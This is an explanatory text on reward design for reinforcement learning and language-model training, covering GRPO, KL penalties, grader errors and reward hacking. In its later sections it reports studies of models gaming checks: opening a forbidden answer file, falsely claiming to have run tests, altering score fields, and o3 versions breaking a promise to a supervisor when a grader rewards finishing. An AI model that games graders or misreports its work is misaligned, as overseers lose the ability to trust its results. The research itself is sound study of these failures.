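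Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons between complete trajectories from possible starting states. Changing the rewards on transitions that no run can reach does not affect these comparisons or preferences between gambles. Neither does potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential.

For text, comparing finished answers therefore does not show how much of the score each token deserves. Suppose one reward function gives 1 at the end of a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another gives 0.6 after a promising first sentence, then 0.4 at the end if the answer is correct or −0.6 if it is wrong. Every answer that begins with that sentence gets the same total under both. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1, but the extra terms also cancel here because every answer ends.

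Comparisons of text provide even less information because people normally compare answers to the same prompt. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) assumes this, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. If a reward model gives a poem 3 and a recipe 2, and the two answer different prompts, the comparisons used to train it do not establish that the poem is the better answer.

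Both theorems depend on the exact pattern of human error. The gap between two rewards is inferred from how often people choose the option with the lower one, so if people never made mistakes, their choices would show only which reward was higher. Real percentages also mix error with disagreement. If 73% of choices favor A, everyone might be slightly unsure and choose A 73% of the time, or 73% of people might be certain of A and the rest certain of B. The formula gives a reward difference of about 1 in both cases.

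### Models that grade against a list

The third source of reward is a second language model, which scores answers against a written list of criteria called a rubric. For a medical question, the rubric might give 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that advises calling an ambulance and avoids jargon, but doesn't ask about medication, gets 7 out of 10.

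Gupta and Joshi report a test that compared a weak grader's verdicts with those of a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the grader wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly denied 6.8% of met ones. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Stronger graders also make mistakes on unclear cases. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 graders were 56% to 85% accurate; guessing would give 50%.

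These rates can change during training, as the answers change. In one medical experiment, the weak grader was wrong about 39% of newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. A strong grader showed no such trend, but it could not correct for omissions in the rubric. In another experiment, models scored 32.0 on a health benchmark when trained on rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

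### How wrong scores affect training

If a checker makes its mistakes at random, they shrink the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. Let ρ⁺ be the share of incorrect answers that it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then scores 1 − ρ⁻ on average and an incorrect one scores ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

This J is a property of the checker and is not the policy score. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two ways of checking answers to the same set of maths problems:

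| Checker | Accepts incorrect answers | Rejects correct answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |

Random errors mostly slow learning as long as J is above zero. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so J alone does not predict the outcome.

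A better checker can greatly improve the results of training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code with another language model as the checker, then measured the results with real tests. The highest average reward on those tests was 0.704 with a small checker and 0.871 with a larger one. The next section covers errors that a model can learn to trigger, which are more dangerous than random ones.

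### From scores to advantages

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, as in the chess-puzzle experiment:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

A_i is the advantage of answer i. In practice, the formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. For four answers, it gives:

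| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The training step then makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Correct answers therefore have a stronger effect when they are rare. If a fraction p of the answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when half are correct and 3.87 when one in 16 is. The model learns nothing when all four scores are equal, as when every answer to a chess puzzle is wrong.

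The method uses the group's mean as an estimate of the prompt's value and applies it to every token in the answer. If an answer starts with a sound step but later goes wrong, training therefore makes the sound step less likely, along with the mistake. Better value estimates for partly written answers, such as those of Chen and colleagues, are meant to correct this.

Subtracting the mean also removes any amount added equally to the score of every answer to a prompt. This is useful with reward models, because their training data don't determine that amount. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can magnify meaningless differences. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

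A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. An older method subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score, which gives +1 and −0.33. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the two methods differ only by a constant factor, here 3/4, which can be offset by changing the training step size.

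### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training methods also subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from the one it started as. For each token, the penalty is

β log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β is now the weight of the penalty. If a token's probability was 0.1 at the start and is now 0.4, the logarithm is 1.39. With β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.07. The average of this logarithm over the model's own choices is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is known as the KL penalty.

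Rafailov and colleagues split the penalty into two parts. The first part adds β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward for every token, so the reward is no longer zero before the final token. It depends only on the state and the action, so it fits the form R(s, a). The second part depends on the current model and encourages varied choices. It belongs to the training objective, not the reward function.

With the penalty, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x becomes proportional to

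π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives a correct and an incorrect answer equally often, the correct answer scores 1 and the incorrect one 0, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.5. After training, the odds of the correct answer are e² to 1, a probability of 88%. If random checking errors reduce the average difference in score to 0.5, the probability is only 73%. Under a KL penalty, random errors can therefore lower the final probability of a correct answer, however long training continues.

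Scaling the rewards therefore changes the best policy, as it changed the taxi driver's random choices, unless the developer scales β by the same factor.

### MiRL: passing the tests and behaving well

A reward can combine two of these sources. Tian and colleagues trained a model to carry out tasks by typing commands, such as finding duplicate photos and moving them to a folder. A test program checks the result, but a model can pass the tests after careless work. For example, it may write that it tested its solution when it did not. If the solution happens to be right, a reward based only on the tests reinforces the false claim.

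To find such habits, they ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 2,017 tasks and had other language models identify and sort its mistakes. Eight recurring kinds, which they call misbehaviours, accounted for 52.1% of the 12,746 wrong steps. MiRL starts each training run just before the point where one of these mistakes occurred, and gives the reward

r = 1 if r_o = 1 and r_e = 1, and 0 otherwise

The outcome term r_o is 1 if all the tests pass. The behaviour term r_e is 1 if a language model, after reading the next five steps, judges that the model avoided the misbehaviour in question. Four runs with different results show how the second term changes the advantages under GRPO's formula:

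| Tests | Misbehaviour | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage from both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Avoided | +1 | +1.73 |
| Passed | Repeated | +1 | −0.58 |
| Failed | Avoided | −1 | −0.58 |
| Failed | Repeated | −1 | −0.58 |

The reward requires a run to both behave well and pass, so the model can't make up for one with the other. If the reward were the sum of the two terms, a run that behaved well but failed would earn as much as one that behaved badly but passed.

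On new examples, the trained model repeated the misbehaviours 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on the judge. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a different one. The agreement between the judges suggests that the model did more than learn to satisfy one of them. TMax-4B, a version of the same starting model trained on test results alone, made false claims 22.5% of the time according to the first judge.

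Performance on the tasks improved too. The table shows the effect of each part of the method on two sets of command-line tasks, with the same number of training tasks in every row:

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, tests only | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Tasks where misbehaviours occur, tests only | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Starting just before a misbehaviour, tests only | 45.3% | 18.0% |
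| The same, with the behaviour term | 51.8% | 21.3% |

TMax-4B scored 47.4% and 20.6%, although it trained on 14,600 tasks instead of 189 and used almost three times as many runs. The lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is small, at 21.1% to 20.2% after 16 more evaluation runs. Tian and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose which saved version of their model to report, which may have raised its score there. They tested one starting model and trained it once with each method, so the results do not show how much scores would vary if training were repeated.

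The stricter reward is also harder to earn. In 42.2% of groups, every run scored zero and the model learned nothing from them, compared with 27.3% for the random tasks scored by tests alone. Another method, which added a rubric score to the test result, had almost no such groups and cost less than half as much to train, but it scored 4.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench Lite. Because it also used different training tasks and full-length runs, the comparison does not show whether requiring both terms works better than adding them.

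## High scores without the intended behaviour

Tian and colleagues judged how their model worked as well as its test results, because a model can work carelessly and still pass every test. A trained program can score well and still do the wrong thing for three reasons. Training may have ended before the program found the behaviour that earns the most reward. The reward may be highest for behaviour nobody wanted. Or the reward may be correct, but the program has learned a rule that agreed with it only in the situations it met during training. The behaviour may look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

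### One pit, two causes

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, separates an exploration failure from a faulty reward on a grid of 5 × 5 cells. The agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. Reaching the goal earns 10, falling into either of two pits earns −10, and both end the episode. Every other step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. The quickest route to the goal takes eight steps, so its return is

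−0.1(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.380

Suppose a student changes the reward for falling into a pit to some other number, R. The nearest pit is four steps from the start. For the first three steps, the routes to the pit and the goal cost the same. On the fourth, the agent either falls into the pit and gets R, or pays 0.1 for each of four more steps and then gets 10. The pit is therefore the better choice if

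R > 0.95⁴ × 10 − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 8.145 − 0.371 = 7.774

Jueng found the same threshold numerically, and trained a Q-learning program with pit rewards on either side of it:

| Reward for a pit | Return from the nearest pit | Return from the goal | Best choice | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
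| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

With a score of +20, the program has found the best policy for its reward. Longer training would only make it dive into pits more reliably, so the student has to change the reward.

At +5, the program earns less than it could. The pit is close to the start and ends the episode, so the program keeps reaching it before the goal. Every training episode ended in a pit, so the goal's higher value never spread back to the start. The program chose a random move 30% of the time, but 600 episodes were not enough for those moves to change the outcome. Q-learning's convergence theorem doesn't rule out this result, because it assumes that the program tries every action in every state infinitely often.

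Jueng at first blamed the +5 result on a faulty reward, then corrected the diagnosis by calculating the optimal policy. That calculation is easy for 25 cells but impossible for most real tasks. The diagnosis also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.44, and for any γ below about 0.85, a pit reward of +5 makes entering the pit the best choice.

### Hackable proxies

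The reward of +5 is not blameless, though. With the original −10, the same program learned to reach the goal. A definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, captures what is wrong with it. They compare the reward function used in training, called the proxy, with a true reward function that represents what the designer wants. The proxy is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π' such that

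J_proxy(π') > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π') < J_true(π)

Switching from policy π to π' then raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Reward hacking occurs when training makes such a switch.

Suppose the true reward for entering a pit is −10 and the proxy reward is +5. An agent that drives into a wall forever loses 0.1 per step, for a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.95) = −2 under both functions. Driving into the pit returns 4.00 under the proxy and −8.86 under the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable, because switching from the wall to the pit raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. This holds even though the best policy under the proxy is the intended one.

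The main result is that very few proxies are unhackable. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is trivial, giving every policy the same score. This is because a policy's score is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two nontrivial scores rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one score and lowers the other. For the same reason, no finite bonus for winning at chess put every pair of policies in the right order.

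With only a few policies, a proxy can be wrong and still safe. Suppose the designer sets the pit reward at −3 instead of −10, and the agent can only go to the goal, hit the wall or dive in:

| Policy | Proxy score (pit −3) | True score (pit −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| Hit the wall for ever | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Dive into the pit | −2.86 | −8.86 |
| Goal 20% of the time, pit 80% | −1.01 | −5.81 |

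The first three rows are in the same order under both functions. Adding the random policy in the last row makes the proxy hackable, because that policy scores higher than hitting the wall under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

The theorem establishes that a harmful pair of policies exists, but training may never move from one to the other. Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so calling a proxy hackable doesn't help a designer choose between two proxies. The designer needs to know which policies each proxy ranks in the wrong order.

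### How many crashes a driving reward accepts

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2023) checks published reward functions for self-driving cars by finding the crash rate at which driving scores the same as not driving. A car that crashes less often than this scores higher by setting out than by staying parked, so the rate is the reward function's implicit threshold for acceptable driving.

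A toy example in Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, has simple figures. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. If the car crashes with probability p, the two choices tie when

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0

which gives p = 1/6. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above a parked car. Few people would.

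To lower the break-even rate to one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 to about a million. That would make learning harder, because a program that still crashes on one trip in ten would average about −100,000 per trip. Staying parked would score better until the program could drive almost perfectly.

Small additions to the reward also change the break-even rate. If the designer subtracts 5 when the car stays parked, to encourage it to set out, the equation becomes 10(1 − p) − 50p = −5, and parking scores better only if the car crashes on more than one trip in four. Knox and colleagues found that such additions, called shaping rewards, are common in work on autonomous driving, so the rate is worth recalculating after each one.

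### Language models that satisfy the checker

For a language model, the proxy is often a program that checks answers, and a model can pass the check without doing the task. The interpretability company Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to open the file almost every time, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire then penalized the shortcut using a probe, a small model that detects particular patterns in a network's internal activity, and reports that the models took the shortcut far less often. The models were about 1/300 the size of the largest ones in use.

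In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, both versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the models took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases and wrote out reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32%. In one case, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones.

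These rates do not apply to everyday use of a released model, but the behaviour also occurs in released models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, a group that tests AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

Ordinary performance scores can fail to show that a model has learned an unintended shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied four controlled environments in which models could learn such shortcuts, including overstating their confidence in an answer or altering a score field they could access. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or rose while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

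### Comparing a person's ranking with the reward's

Designers can look for faults before training by asking a person to rank several courses of behaviour, then calculating how the reward function ranks them. Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison into a number called the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

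In the driving example, a person would probably rank the four possibilities differently from the reward function:

| Behaviour | Expected return | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Trip with a 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree and there are no ties, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Doubling the crash penalty to 100 lowers the return of the risky trip to −1, which puts all six pairs in the right order and raises σ to 1. But σ covers only the behaviours chosen for comparison, and the break-even crash rate is still one in eleven. A car that crashes on one trip in twenty would have an expected return of 4.5 and outrank a parked one.

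Scaling the rewards does not change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided the behaviours in each pair have the same starting distribution. Two reward functions that express the same goal in different numbers therefore get the same result.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers in a study with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The agent in the task moves around a small grid with food and water in its corners. It should spend as little time hungry as possible but cannot eat while thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time from the reward functions alone, 93% when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when they had both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings.

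The ranking in this study came from a formula, the number of steps without hunger, instead of an expert. The experiment therefore tested whether designers can use a correct ranking, but not whether people can supply one. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times excluded the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

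A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 practitioners a harder task, setting eight weights in the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of the pairs. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

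Programs trained on those six people's final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for programs trained on the other five people's. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. They still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

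Because this was so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient. The loss for one comparison is 1 − tanh(αd), where d is the return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, and α sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences. This loss never exceeds 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair misranked by 10 points has a loss of about 10, and the loss keeps growing with the error, so a single mislabelled comparison can have a large effect. On three simulated control tasks, the new loss did as well as the usual one or better.

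### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now write many reward functions for robots and simulations. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write reward functions for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway driving. They compared the results with a known reward function, using the alignment coefficient on 500 trajectories. Alignment was often no better when the model received an extremely detailed description of the known function than when it received none.

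One method split the design of a reward function into steps. Language models first proposed a few measurable quantities, such as hospital capacity and the severity of a lockdown. The method then generated pairs of outcomes, collected a preference for each pair, and fitted weights to the preferences. The resulting reward functions were better aligned than those the language model wrote directly, and producing them required no trials in the environment. The preferences came from the known reward function or from a language model, so it is still unknown how well the method works with people's preferences.

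The more common approach is iterative reward design, in which a language model writes a reward function, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the function based on the results. Training is needed because first attempts vary so much in quality. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions that all passed a check for errors, but the policies trained on them pressed the button between 0% and 89% of the time.

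*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 design choices taken from them or newly proposed. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that scored highest under its own reward during training
- summarizing the feedback to the language model
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- including four turns of history in the prompt

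Two of the researchers then watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Of 67 learned policies for humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two movement routines by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked on the spot, and both earned about as much as the learned policies.

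The fault lies partly in the benchmarks' own human-designed rewards, which the study used to measure success, so a better search for reward functions would not correct it. Reviewing video can also miss failures, because contact forces are hard to see. One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch although it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how common they are.

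A less demanding check compares the shaped reward with the success rate during training. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise a warning if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. They send the warning and the training results back to the language model, which rewrites the reward function. On a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%.

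The warnings may account for little of the improvement, since much of it remained when the language model received a fixed list of common mistakes instead. When Wang and colleagues gave that list to both the one-shot and the iterative versions, none of six comparisons showed a significant benefit from iteration after correction for multiple tests. The warnings can also be false on walking and running tasks, which have no simple measure of success. On Jueng's grid, comparing reward with arrivals at the goal would trigger a warning at both +5 and +20, but would not show which of the two problems had occurred.

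### Does reward become the goal?

A program can also fail when the reward is correct and exploration is thorough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' study, cites a well-known example. A program earned a reward for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, which collected every coin during training, so its scores matched those of a program that looked for the coin. The difference appears only when someone moves the coin, and the remedy is to vary the coin's position during training.

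Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses "motivation" for a pattern that makes a program more likely to take actions it predicts will lead to some result. The term describes how outputs depend on inputs, so it requires no claim about the program's inner life. In this sense, the coin program aims at the right-hand end, and a program that aims at reward would change its behaviour whenever its predictions about the reward changed.

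Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the common assumption that, since training increases reward, reinforcement learning produces programs that seek it. The argument starts from what a training step does. In GRPO, for example, the reward determines whether the step makes an answer more or less likely, and by how much, but the reward is not part of the text the model reads, and the model need not represent it. When a step makes an answer more likely, it strengthens whatever computation produced that answer, such as the algebra used to solve an equation.

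On this view, reward would become the goal only if computations about reward produced well-rewarded answers often enough for training to strengthen them. Turner considered this possible but not the default. The argument is sound as a description of the training step, and the coin program supports it, but it does not show which computations a particular training process will strengthen.

Language models may still learn to seek reward, because they have read a great deal about training and grading and can reason about graders from the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning. A model with another goal, such as keeping its influence, would first have to work out that high scores served that goal.

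Højmark and colleagues argue that predicting what the grader will reward is a good strategy under almost any reward function, and that training cannot easily remove it. When the grader is accurate, a model that does this gives the same answers and gets the same scores as one that does what the developer wants, but it scores higher when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers because of their format. A model that answers correctly averages 0.9, while one that also predicts which formats the checker accepts can average 1.

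The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Turner's argument is compatible with reward becoming a goal under some conditions. The other side argues that language model training meets those conditions. Whether it does is a question about how trained models behave.

### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the documents for the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference between the copies:

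gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

Here f is a harmless habit, such as using double quotation marks instead of single ones. If a copy uses double quotation marks 90% of the time when the grader rewards them and 10% when users want them, the gap is 80 percentage points. If the copy follows the users' preference instead, the gap is negative.

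The documents give the grader a preference that conflicts with someone else's because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, the models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that wrote code the grader's way might therefore have been trying to please the user. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because a model may treat such a statement as a test and answer accordingly.

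To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps matched each version's training target. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. Redwood Research also supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points on one coding habit, compared with 33 for the original. In a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

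They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

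A further test replaced the coding habits with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not complete its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
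|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, the late version's rate was 87%, close to its rate before it saw any documents. It mostly kept its promise only after reading that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

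The results come from one training run of one family of models, without safety training and mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. A small gap could mean either that the model does not follow the grader or that the documents had no effect. Differences in how convincing the documents are could favour one party in any single measurement, but they cannot explain why the gap grew between versions trained on the same documents. The method does not show whether a model aims at the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

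A separate experiment suggests that the behaviour can depend heavily on context. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. This version cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests from ordinary users as reliably as the normal model. It complied with some harmful requests when a grader was clearly visible and the prompt included a notice that its answer would be graded.

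Training may favour reward-seeking, the general strategy of predicting the grader, because training environments vary. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training take place in one environment. Every round can reinforce both reward-seeking and a habit that works only in that environment, so the habit stays ahead if it was more common to begin with. If the same rounds are spread evenly across 100 environments, each such habit can be reinforced in only ten of them, while reward-seeking can still be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* shows in a simplified mathematical model that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

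If real training works the same way, the remedy for the coin program, more varied environments, removes narrow habits but may encourage reward-seeking instead. The o3 results cannot test this hypothesis because the versions that Højmark and colleagues compared differed in training time, and nobody varied the range of environments while holding the amount of training fixed.
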